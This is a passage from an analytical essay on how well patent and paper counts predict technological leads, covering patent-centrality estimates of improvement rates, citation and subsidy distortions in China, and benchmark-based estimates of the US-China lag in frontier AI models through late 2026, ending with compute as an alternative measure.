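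The number of patents correlated so weakly with technical progress that the result could be due to chance. Setting a threshold for highly cited patents, as analysts often do with papers, worked only slightly better. Early citations were the best guide, followed narrowly by how recent the cited patents were. Both of these correlations were strong enough that luck was a very unlikely explanation, even with ten measures tested on 28 technologies, and they held up when Benson and Magee repeatedly split the technologies randomly in half.

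The last row shows that technologies whose patents cited more scientific literature did not improve noticeably faster, which is some evidence against the argument that research papers lead to products. However, the measure was crude, and a technology may depend on science that its patents don't cite.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, did better with a measure called centrality. Patents cite earlier patents, forming chains of citations, and a patent is central if many of the chains connecting other patents pass through it. Older patents and those in busy fields would score higher simply because of their age or field. To correct for this, they shuffled the citations many times, keeping the number that each patent made and received, and compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled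 networks. The average centrality of a technology's patents accounted for 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates across 30 technologies.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, then applied a version of the method to 1,757 technologies, which together include 97 percent of the US patents they studied. Leaving out a small statistical correction, their equation is:

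$$k \approx e^{6.217X - 4.974}$$

*X* is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in *X* multiplies the estimated rate by almost 1.9. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 229 percent for software that manages computer networks.

The number of patents explained only about 2 percent of the variation in these estimates. Pharmaceuticals, with 118,000 patents, had an estimated rate of 7 percent, while a class of engine-control software with 287 patents had a rate of 176 percent. The shuffling partly removes the effect of a field's size, which weakens this result as evidence against simple counts. Benson and Magee's test is fairer because it used measured improvement, and the patent count explained about 11 percent of the variation in it.

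*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the measured rates of improvement beside the estimates from patents.

| Technology | Measured rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 43% | 45% |
| Processors | 36% | 44% |
| Solar cells | 10% | 16% |
| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |

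The estimate was within a factor of two for 21 of the 30 technologies. That is respectable, but the researchers had fitted the equation to these same technologies, so it may be less accurate for new ones.

Centrality predicts which technologies will improve quickly. It doesn't predict which country will lead in them, because the method pools patents from all countries. A Japanese and an American patent on the same kind of battery, for example, both count towards one estimate for batteries. An analyst could calculate the average centrality of each country's patents, but these studies don't test whether that average predicts national leads.

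The rates are still useful for judging how serious a lag is. If both countries improve at rate *k* and one is *L* years behind, the leader's product is better by a factor of:

$$e^{kL}$$

At the measured rates of improvement, a two-year lag means that the leader's memory chips hold about 2.4 times as much data as the follower's, while its batteries store only 15 percent more energy per kilogram.

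### What a citation records

Analysts often treat a citation as a sign that one inventor learned from another. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) tested this in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* by asking inventors about patents that their own patents cited and, as a placebo, about a similar patent that they did not cite. Inventors were more likely to have learned from the cited patents, but perhaps half of the citations reflected no apparent communication.

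Many patent citations come from examiners rather than inventors. Juan Alcácer, Michelle Gittelman and Bhaven Sampat (2009) studied US patents granted from 2001 to 2003 and found that examiners had added 63 percent of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40 percent of patents. An examiner's citation can still show that an earlier invention mattered, which may be why weighting patents by citations works as a measure of their value, but it is poor evidence that knowledge passed from one country to another.

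Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen (2013) compared citations in patents with what American research managers said about their use of public research. Citations reflected published knowledge fairly well, and citations to papers were a better guide than citations to patents. But citations missed much of what firms learned through contracts and private contacts, including much of the know-how that Gilli and Gilli consider decisive.

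The largest dispute over paper citations is about countries that cite themselves. In *Paper Tiger?* (2024), Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay compared each country's citations to its own papers with the number expected from its share of world research. China had the largest excess of any major country in nearly every field. After they corrected for this excess, China ranked fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

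That correction may go too far. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), an earlier study of papers by elite chemists by the same three economists, found that American researchers cited Chinese papers 28 percent less than papers of similar quality from other foreign countries. If foreigners overlook good Chinese work, foreign citations understate its quality, and discarding the extra Chinese citations gives China too little credit. China's true position probably lies between the raw and corrected rankings.

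Correcting for home citations also doesn't necessarily make a count better at predicting products. China's huge share of highly cited battery research correctly indicated its lead in making batteries, and the correction would have weakened that signal.

Home citations can also rise when citations are rewarded. Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich (2019) tracked the share of citations that large Western countries and Japan received from their own researchers. Italy's share rose sharply after a 2011 reform made citation figures important for academic promotion. The other countries had no similar rise, so Italian researchers were probably citing themselves and their friends more.

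For Chinese patents, Philipp Boeing and Elisabeth Mueller (2019) found that citations from foreign patents were a reasonable sign of quality, but that citations from other Chinese patents were biased upwards. An analyst can therefore correct much of the home bias by counting only foreign citations, though these are fewer and take longer to accumulate.

### Paying for patents and papers

Shanghai began to subsidise patent applications in 1999, and almost every Chinese province had a similar programme by 2007. Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi (2015) linked Chinese patents with official surveys of large and medium-sized companies and estimated that the subsidies had raised the number of patents by more than 30 percent. The patents also tended to have narrower claims. They measured this by counting the nouns in each claim, since a claim that specifies more parts usually covers fewer products.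 Patent counts still rose and fell with companies' research spending and financial results, so they still had some value as a measure.

The Chinese city of Zhangjiagang increased its patent subsidy in 2006. Zhen Lei, Zhen Sun and Brian Wright (2012) compared it with neighbouring cities and found that applicants filed more patents, but largely by dividing their inventions among more applications. The subsidy seems to have had the same effect as Japan's old rules on claims.

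Moser's evidence appears to point the other way. In 1851 a British patent could cost up to $37,000 in 2000 dollars and an American one only $618, yet similar shares of British and American exhibits had patents. This is probably because committees had already chosen the exhibits for their merit. A subsidy mostly adds patents on ideas that no committee would have picked, and a large enough subsidy makes a patent profitable even if nobody uses the invention.

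In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by that June and for granted patents by 2025. The effect differed greatly between invention patents, which the office examines fully, and utility models, which are short-term patents on minor inventions that it grants without a full examination.

| Patents granted in China | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
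| Utility models | 3.12 million | 2.09 million | −33% |
| Invention patents | 0.70 million | 0.92 million | +32% |
| Both | 3.82 million | 3.01 million | −21% |

Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that Chinese invention was declining steeply. The patent office was also rejecting more of the dubious applications and trying to examine the others faster, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from the subsidies.

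Universities had an incentive to patent because patents counted towards rankings and promotions. In the patent office's 2022 survey, only 3.9 percent of universities' invention patents were in industrial use, compared with 48 percent of companies'. Zhang's figure of under 4 percent for university research may come from this survey, though research can be used even if the patents from it are not.

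Chinese universities also paid for papers. *Publish or impoverish*, by Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu (2017), collected the rules of 100 universities and found bonuses from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. By 2016 the average for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan (2011) studied such payments in several countries, using submissions to *Science* from 2000 to 2009. Cash bonuses were associated with many more submissions, but not with more published papers. Countries that rewarded publication with career advancement instead of cash had more of both.

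In February 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on publication counts when judging researchers. China's output kept growing, and its share of the world's science and engineering papers rose from 23 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Some universities may have found other ways to pay, and promotions still depended partly on papers. But this growth suggests that bonuses were not the main cause of China's rise in publications. Increases in the number of researchers and the money they had to spend probably mattered more.

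### What corrections can repair

Each correction deals with a particular fault, and most introduce a smaller one.

| Correction | What it repairs | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting patents by citations | Low-value patents | Citations take years to arrive |
| Dividing by the share of inventions patented | Uneven coverage of industries | Estimates of the share vary widely |
| Counting claims instead of patents | Inventions split among several patents | Narrow claims count as much as broad ones |
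| Counting only patents filed in several countries | Bias towards home inventors, and many subsidised patents | Firms with a large home market may not file abroad |
| Discounting home citations | Countries that mostly cite themselves | Foreigners may overlook good work |

An analyst can combine several of these corrections, and the result should be much better than a raw total for civilian technologies that companies sell abroad. But no correction can account for a secret weapons programme. The R&D 100 awards offer little help in estimating the size of such a programme because they include very few weapons.

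Know-how is just as hard to detect from patent counts. Moser mentions that Swiss watchmakers could not make steel good enough to copy the tiny files that British craftsmen used. Britain's technological lead in those files rested on skills the craftsmen had learned at work. Only about one in twenty British mining and metallurgy exhibits in 1851 had a patent, and the prize-winners were hardly more likely to have one.

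## Frontier AI in the United States and China: counts against model tests

Artificial intelligence allows a more direct test of publication and patent counts than chips or jet engines do. An analyst can test American and Chinese models on the same problems the week the models come out, without waiting for a captured aircraft or a teardown. American models have ranked first in broad comparisons of this kind since 2023, even though China has led most counts of AI papers and patents over the same period.

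### Papers, patents and notable models

The counts usually come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. Its 2021 edition found that China had passed the United States in citations to AI journal articles in 2020, with 20.7 percent of the world total against 19.8 percent. American researchers kept a clear lead in conference papers, which matter more in AI than in most sciences. The table uses figures from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions.

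| Measure | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to AI papers | 2023 | 13.0% | 22.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2023 | 14.2% | 69.7% |
| Notable AI models | 2023 | 61 | 15 |
| Notable AI models | 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |

The United States does better when the count of papers is more selective. Total counts are the least useful for predicting which country leads. China produced 23.2 percent of the world's AI papers in 2023. India produced 9.2 percent, about the same share as the United States, but no Indian company has built a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time).

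Patent counts track AI products even less closely than publication counts do. According to the 2024 edition, the American share of AI patents fell from 54.1 percent in 2010 to 20.9 percent in 2022, while American companies built most of the leading models. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 38,000 patent families from China over ten years and about 6,300 from the United States. The three largest owners were Tencent, Ping An Insurance and Baidu. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, seems to have filed no patents before 2023. Microsoft likewise filed few or none in the 1980s.

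The count of notable models ranks the two countries correctly, but it is only partly independent of the other measures, because a model can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art or by being highly cited. The count also gives a record-breaking model the same weight as a modest one, so it can't show how far ahead the leader is.

### Two forecasts

In March 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle extrapolated trends in the American and Chinese shares of highly cited AI papers. In 2018 the United States had 29 percent of the most-cited 10 percent of papers, down from 47 percent in 1982, and China had 26.5 percent. They projected that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 50 percent in 2019, the most-cited 10 percent in 2020 and the most-cited 1 percent by 2025.

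This forecast can be scored because it has a method and a deadline. CSET dated the crossover to 2016 for the top 10 percent and found the two countries level in 2019 for the top 5 percent, so Cady and Etzioni were right about the direction and, if anything, too cautious about the date. The projection for the top 1 percent is harder to judge because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. Stanford's top 100 doesn't settle it either, because it covers a much narrower group, roughly the top 0.04 percent of the about 242,000 AI papers that appeared in 2023.

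Extrapolating the trend worked better here than it had for Japan's patents, but Cady and Etzioni were using past paper counts to predict later ones. Anyone who read their forecast as one about products would have expected Chinese models to take the lead in the early 2020s. The leading models of those years, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, both came from OpenAI.

ASPI's claim that its tracker had made DeepSeek foreseeable is harder to assess, because ASPI made it after the event. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and its quality surprised many people in Washington. For 2018 to 2022, ASPI had ranked China ahead in machine learning and roughly level with the United States in natural language processing, the field closest to chatbots. An official who believed those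 rankings would have correctly expected good Chinese language models.

The rankings didn't show when a Chinese model would approach the frontier, though, or how close it would come. Nobody could have singled out DeepSeek from them, because the company was too new to have much of a publication record. Testing DeepSeek's earlier models would have given a more specific warning, since the company released V2 in May 2024 and V3 a few weeks before R1.

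ASPI's theory of how papers become products has some support. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. The universities that raised China's paper count had also trained DeepSeek's staff.

### Fitting ability and difficulty together

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Raw percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because one may be much easier than another and few models are tested on all of them. Testers therefore use item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time.

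Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 60 percent on one test, model B scores 80 percent on another, and model C scores 40 percent on A's test and 90 percent on B's. A did better than C on the first test, and C did better than B on the second, so A is probably the strongest of the three, even though B scored higher than A on an easier test.

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, uses the simplest version of the theory. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

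$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of completing the task. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

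$$\text{score}_{ib} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_i - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the ability needed to score 50 percent on benchmark *b*, and *α* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

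Both formulas make the strong assumption that a single number can represent a model's ability. A model that is excellent at designing web pages but poor at mathematics gets a middling score that describes neither skill accurately.

### Looking back and looking forward

A gap in points becomes a lag once someone decides which way to measure it. The backward lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. With *L* for the leader's score and *F* for the follower's, the backward lag *b* and the forward lag *f* at time *t* satisfy:

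$$L(t - b) = F(t) \qquad F(t + f) = L(t)$$

If both countries improve at constant rates, the backward lag is the gap divided by the leader's rate, and the forward lag is the gap divided by the follower's. For example, if the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower gains 12, and the gap is seven points, the backward lag is six months and the forward lag is seven. Nearly every published figure is a backward lag, because calculating it requires only past scores. The forward lag is more useful to a government that wants to know how much time it has, but it is a forecast.

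Epoch AI calculated the backward lag for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It took the best Chinese model available that day and looked up when the best American model had last been at that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, with the maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that set a record in the period came from the United States.

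The next table extends the series with Epoch's scores as of September 2026. It covers six models that were the best in China when they came out, and gives two lags for each. The shorter lag runs from the release of the first American model to score higher than the Chinese model. The longer one runs from the release of the American record-holder that the Chinese model had just passed.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Lag at release, in months |
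|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |

The lag does not narrow steadily in these figures. They also make China look closer than it usually is, because a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model and then grows by a day every day until its next release. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, was between seven and eight months behind. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to about five months.

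The scores are also inexact. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be almost eight months if the true score were at the bottom of that range, and less than three months if it were at the top.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The table shows most of the benchmarks CAISI used, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

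| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 90% |
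| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

The problems in the first two rows are not public, and DeepSeek's score is more than 30 points lower on both. On the public tests of science and mathematics, it scores almost the same. The most likely reason is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, either deliberately or because the questions leak into the training data. But the private tests also cover different skills, so part of the difference may be real specialisation. CAISI found a similar pattern the previous November, when Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1 percent to 91.8 on one mathematics contest but scored 40.0 against 73.5 on a set of security problems.

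In CAISI's overall fit, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by:

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves 10 percent of tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 61 percent of them.

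The ratio of 14 is much larger than the odds ratios in the table, mostly because scores averaged over easy and hard tasks understate the gap between two models. On PortBench, for example, the ratio is only about 4.5, and it is no more than about five on any benchmark where GPT-5.5 scored below 100 percent. If half of a benchmark's tasks are hard and half are easy, and DeepSeek solves 10 percent of the hard ones and 90 percent of the easy ones, its total is 50 percent. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 61 percent and 99 percent, for a total of 80 percent. Its overall odds would then be 80 to 20, only four times DeepSeek's even odds.

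CAISI is open to suspicion because it is an American government body ranking American companies against a Chinese rival. Its 2025 report found DeepSeek's models behind on performance, cost and security, and the programmer Eric Hartford attacked it as politics presented as science. Outsiders also can't check private tests. CAISI did take some precautions. It chose its benchmarks in advance, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Still, some tests set a fixed limit on how much text a model could process, which may have hurt a model that needs longer to reach an answer.

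The ECI is a useful check, since Epoch has no reason to favour Washington. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it, just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI also found the two models about equal. The more serious problem is CAISI's choice of model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 151.0 on the ECI, though the intervals overlap. Judged by Kimi K2.6, China was five to six and a half months behind in late April. The eight-month figure is therefore fair for DeepSeek but probably a little too long for China as a whole.

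### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

In the same spring, Stanford's 2026 AI Index judged that the performance gap between the two countries had effectively closed. It reported that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, with 1,503 points to 1,464. The scores come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess federations use to rank players.

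The difference, 39 points, has a definite meaning. The expected share of votes for the American model is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

The percentage has no such meaning, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Without changing any predictions, Arena could shrink the gap to 1.6 percent by adding 1,000 points to every rating, or widen it to 8.4 percent by subtracting 1,000.

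A 56 percent share of the votes is still a small lead, and Stanford was right to report that ordinary users could hardly tell the two models apart, but most people's questions don't test the limits of either model. On the ECI in the middle of that March, the best American model was about ten points ahead of the best Chinese one, which was at a level American models had reached seven to nine months earlier.

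Other percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale behind them. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent by October. A reader can't tell from these figures whether 3 percent means a lag of two weeks or a year.

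### The argument over Kimi K3

The strongest case so far that China had caught up came in the summer of 2026. In June the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, then the best American model, on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous seven weeks.

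The most detailed reply was *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic work. None tested computer security, biology or chemistry, and none was a demanding test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, which is such a test, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's results supported a claim of rough parity in programming, but Kimi K3 lost to Claude Fable 5 more often than it won on Moonshot's own list.

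The estimated lag depended heavily on the index used. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world on its index, which leans towards agentic and short programming tasks, and scaling01 used that index to estimate a lag of about one and a half months. On the ECI, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. That estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from benchmark results published by Epoch and Moonshot. Epoch's own score, as of September, is 157.3, which is also between those two models' scores and so gives the same range.

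The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American government institutes on one of the subjects missing from Moonshot's list.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model reached the most serious outcome, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

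Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The institutes called the results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall security score rests on a single benchmark, but the gap is large enough to make overall parity hard to believe. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which was only a month older.

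The same analyst tried to estimate the forward lag, using Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic gave this model to selected partners in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. If the trend for Chinese models as a group continued, one would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. On Moonshot's trend, one would reach it in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after. Both lags are longer than the backward lag. Unlike ASPI's forecasts, these have dates, and the first date is this month.

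### The lag at the end of 2026

American companies widened their lead again in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that it has an ECI of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra.

Estimating the lag now requires guessing how far Chinese models have advanced. If none had improved on Kimi K3 by 9 November, the lag that day was between eight and nine months. That is an upper limit, since Chinese companies had released several models since July. If the best Chinese score had instead kept rising at its January-to-July rate, it would have reached about 163.5 by then, just above the score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The lag would then have been about five months. That probably understates the lag, because the January-to-July rate includes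 an unusually big jump at the end. In a late-November news analysis, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

The Artificial Analysis index also suggests a widening gap. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that by 8 December no Chinese model was in the index's top ten. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 12 points a little over a month earlier, but the best American score had since risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by only one.

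Huxiu adds that the gap was only four points in January, but that comparison isn't reliable because Artificial Analysis has since released a new version of its index. The new version gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55 percent to complex agentic tasks. Given what CAISI found, both changes would probably lower Chinese scores, so some of the gap's growth since January comes from the change in the index. The growth in the last month seems to be real.

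The price advantage CAISI found in DeepSeek V4 Pro is also much less secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08.

The best estimate of China's backward lag at the end of 2026 is six to nine months, about the same as the average since 2023. Chinese models have improved greatly over those three years, but American models have improved at much the same rate.

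### Unpublished research and unreleased models

Paper counts and model tests both depend on what companies choose to make public, and the leading American companies have been publishing less. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. DeepSeek, by contrast, published a detailed account of R1, and a version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

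Secrecy at American companies pushes the counts towards China. If an American company keeps a method to itself and a Chinese company works out the same method and publishes it, only China's total rises. Similarly, American and British physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, so their work was missing from the journals that Flyorov read in 1942. Today's secrecy is less complete, because anyone can use the resulting model and see that it works.

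Tests miss the models that companies don't release, and this error seems to favour China too. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, competitive or business reasons. Nearly all the best Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese laboratories are probably withholding less, though no outsider can be sure.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how far internal models can be ahead of public ones. Anthropic's staff had some version of it from 24 February 2026. The first public model to match its estimated score was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. An analyst with access to Anthropic's internal models would therefore have put the American frontier about two months further ahead than an analyst using only public models. This estimate rests on one model with an uncertain score, and the gap may vary over time. Still, a published lag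 of six months could easily be eight.

Epoch gives a second reason to think public figures understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than expected from their public scores, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in CAISI's evaluation. Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if, given the data, there was at least a 5 percent chance that it was as good. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

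### The right direction and the wrong order

The counts correctly showed that China was rising. In 2019 Cady and Etzioni, CSET and others all saw China's share of good AI papers growing quickly, and China is now the only country besides the United States whose models come within a year of the frontier. But an analyst might well have picked China without looking at paper counts, because it also had the second-largest economy, several very large internet companies and a government plan, published in 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030.

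Most of the counts have so far been wrong about which country would lead in model performance. They have shown China ahead in highly cited AI papers for seven to ten years, and in patents for longer, but no Chinese model has held the overall lead in all that time. Under the ten-year limit that the jet engine forecast failed to meet, a count that first put China ahead in 2016 has failed as a forecast this year, and one that first did so in 2019 will fail in 2029 if no Chinese model has taken the lead by then.

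Counts for natural language processing matched the ranking of language models better than counts for AI as a whole, which also cover face recognition, medical imaging, robotics and much else that has little to do with chatbots. CSET's count for natural language processing put the United States ahead, as did ASPI's tracker until December 2025, and this was the right order for language models. The evidence from memory chips and from CSET's clusters of papers also favours counting in the smallest field that still contains the product. ASPI's latest editions put China ahead in natural language processing as well, which allows a clean test of publication counts. If they give early warning, Chinese language models should take the lead within the next ten years.

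China already leads in open-weight models. In its July assessment, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it, and Kimi K3 then surpassed it. This lead may matter more than having the most capable model overall to a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, or to a government worried about depending on American suppliers. The counts match China's lead in open-weight models.

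No publication or patent count could have tracked the lag between American and Chinese models, because it changed too quickly. The lag fell from nearly eight months to about five on a single day in July and was probably growing again by November. ASPI's March 2026 edition covers papers from 2021 to 2025, so almost two of its five years came before ChatGPT, and citations take more years to accumulate.

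## Computing power as an alternative measure

Most counts of AI papers and patents put China ahead, while tests of the models themselves put the United States ahead. Some analysts would rather count chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI models. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. By all the main public estimates, American companies have far more of these chips than Chinese companies and use much more compute to train their largest models. Computing power therefore correctly indicates which country leads in AI, but it is a much worse measure of how large the lead is.

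### The case for counting chips

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text, which researchers call its loss. When they divided the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. Increasing the compute tenfold cut the loss by about 11 percent at every scale tested. A developer could therefore estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it. Nobody has found a comparable law linking a country's papers to its products.

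Chip counts are also harder to inflate than patent counts. A city can pay inventors to split one idea into five patents, but it can't split a chip to raise the count. Only a few companies design or make the best AI chips, and nearly all the advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan, so most appear in customs records.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the strongest version of the argument. It calls compute the most important ingredient of AI development and attributes most past gains in capability to using more of it. It argues that talent, data and better algorithms also matter but are useless without enough compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter chip export controls, so it benefits if policymakers accept this argument.

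A chip count can still measure effort rather than capability. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* that many of China's new AI data centres stood largely idle, citing some Chinese press accounts that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had rushed to build the centres, much as local governments had once rushed to subsidise patents.

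### Soviet computers in 1970

American intelligence applied a crude version of this measure to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969 and about 800 in 1970, compared with about 90,000 and 16,000 in the United States. The United States therefore made about 17 times as many computers from 1955 to 1969 and 20 times as many in 1970.

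The CIA counted machines without adding up their computing power. Soviet factories were still using transistors that were becoming obsolete and had not begun serial production of computers with integrated circuits. Even the largest Soviet machines had small memories. The American lead in total computing power was therefore almost certainly larger than its lead in the number of machines.

This count was a much better guide than the figures on graduates and budgets that had led the CIA to expect rough parity in computing by 1967. It also fits the lags of three to more than ten years that the agency found in 1985. But a ratio of 20 to one can't be converted into a lag in years. The CIA also thought that year that Soviet engineers might be able to "design around" a gap in technology for high-priority uses, and Chinese AI developers have since done something similar.

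### One model, a country's stock and a year's supply

A claim that the United States has some multiple of China's compute can refer to the training compute of one model, a country's stock of AI chips, or its yearly supply of new ones, and the ratios differ greatly. The first row of the table uses Epoch AI's model data, and the other two use Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Quantity | United States | China | Ratio |
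|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
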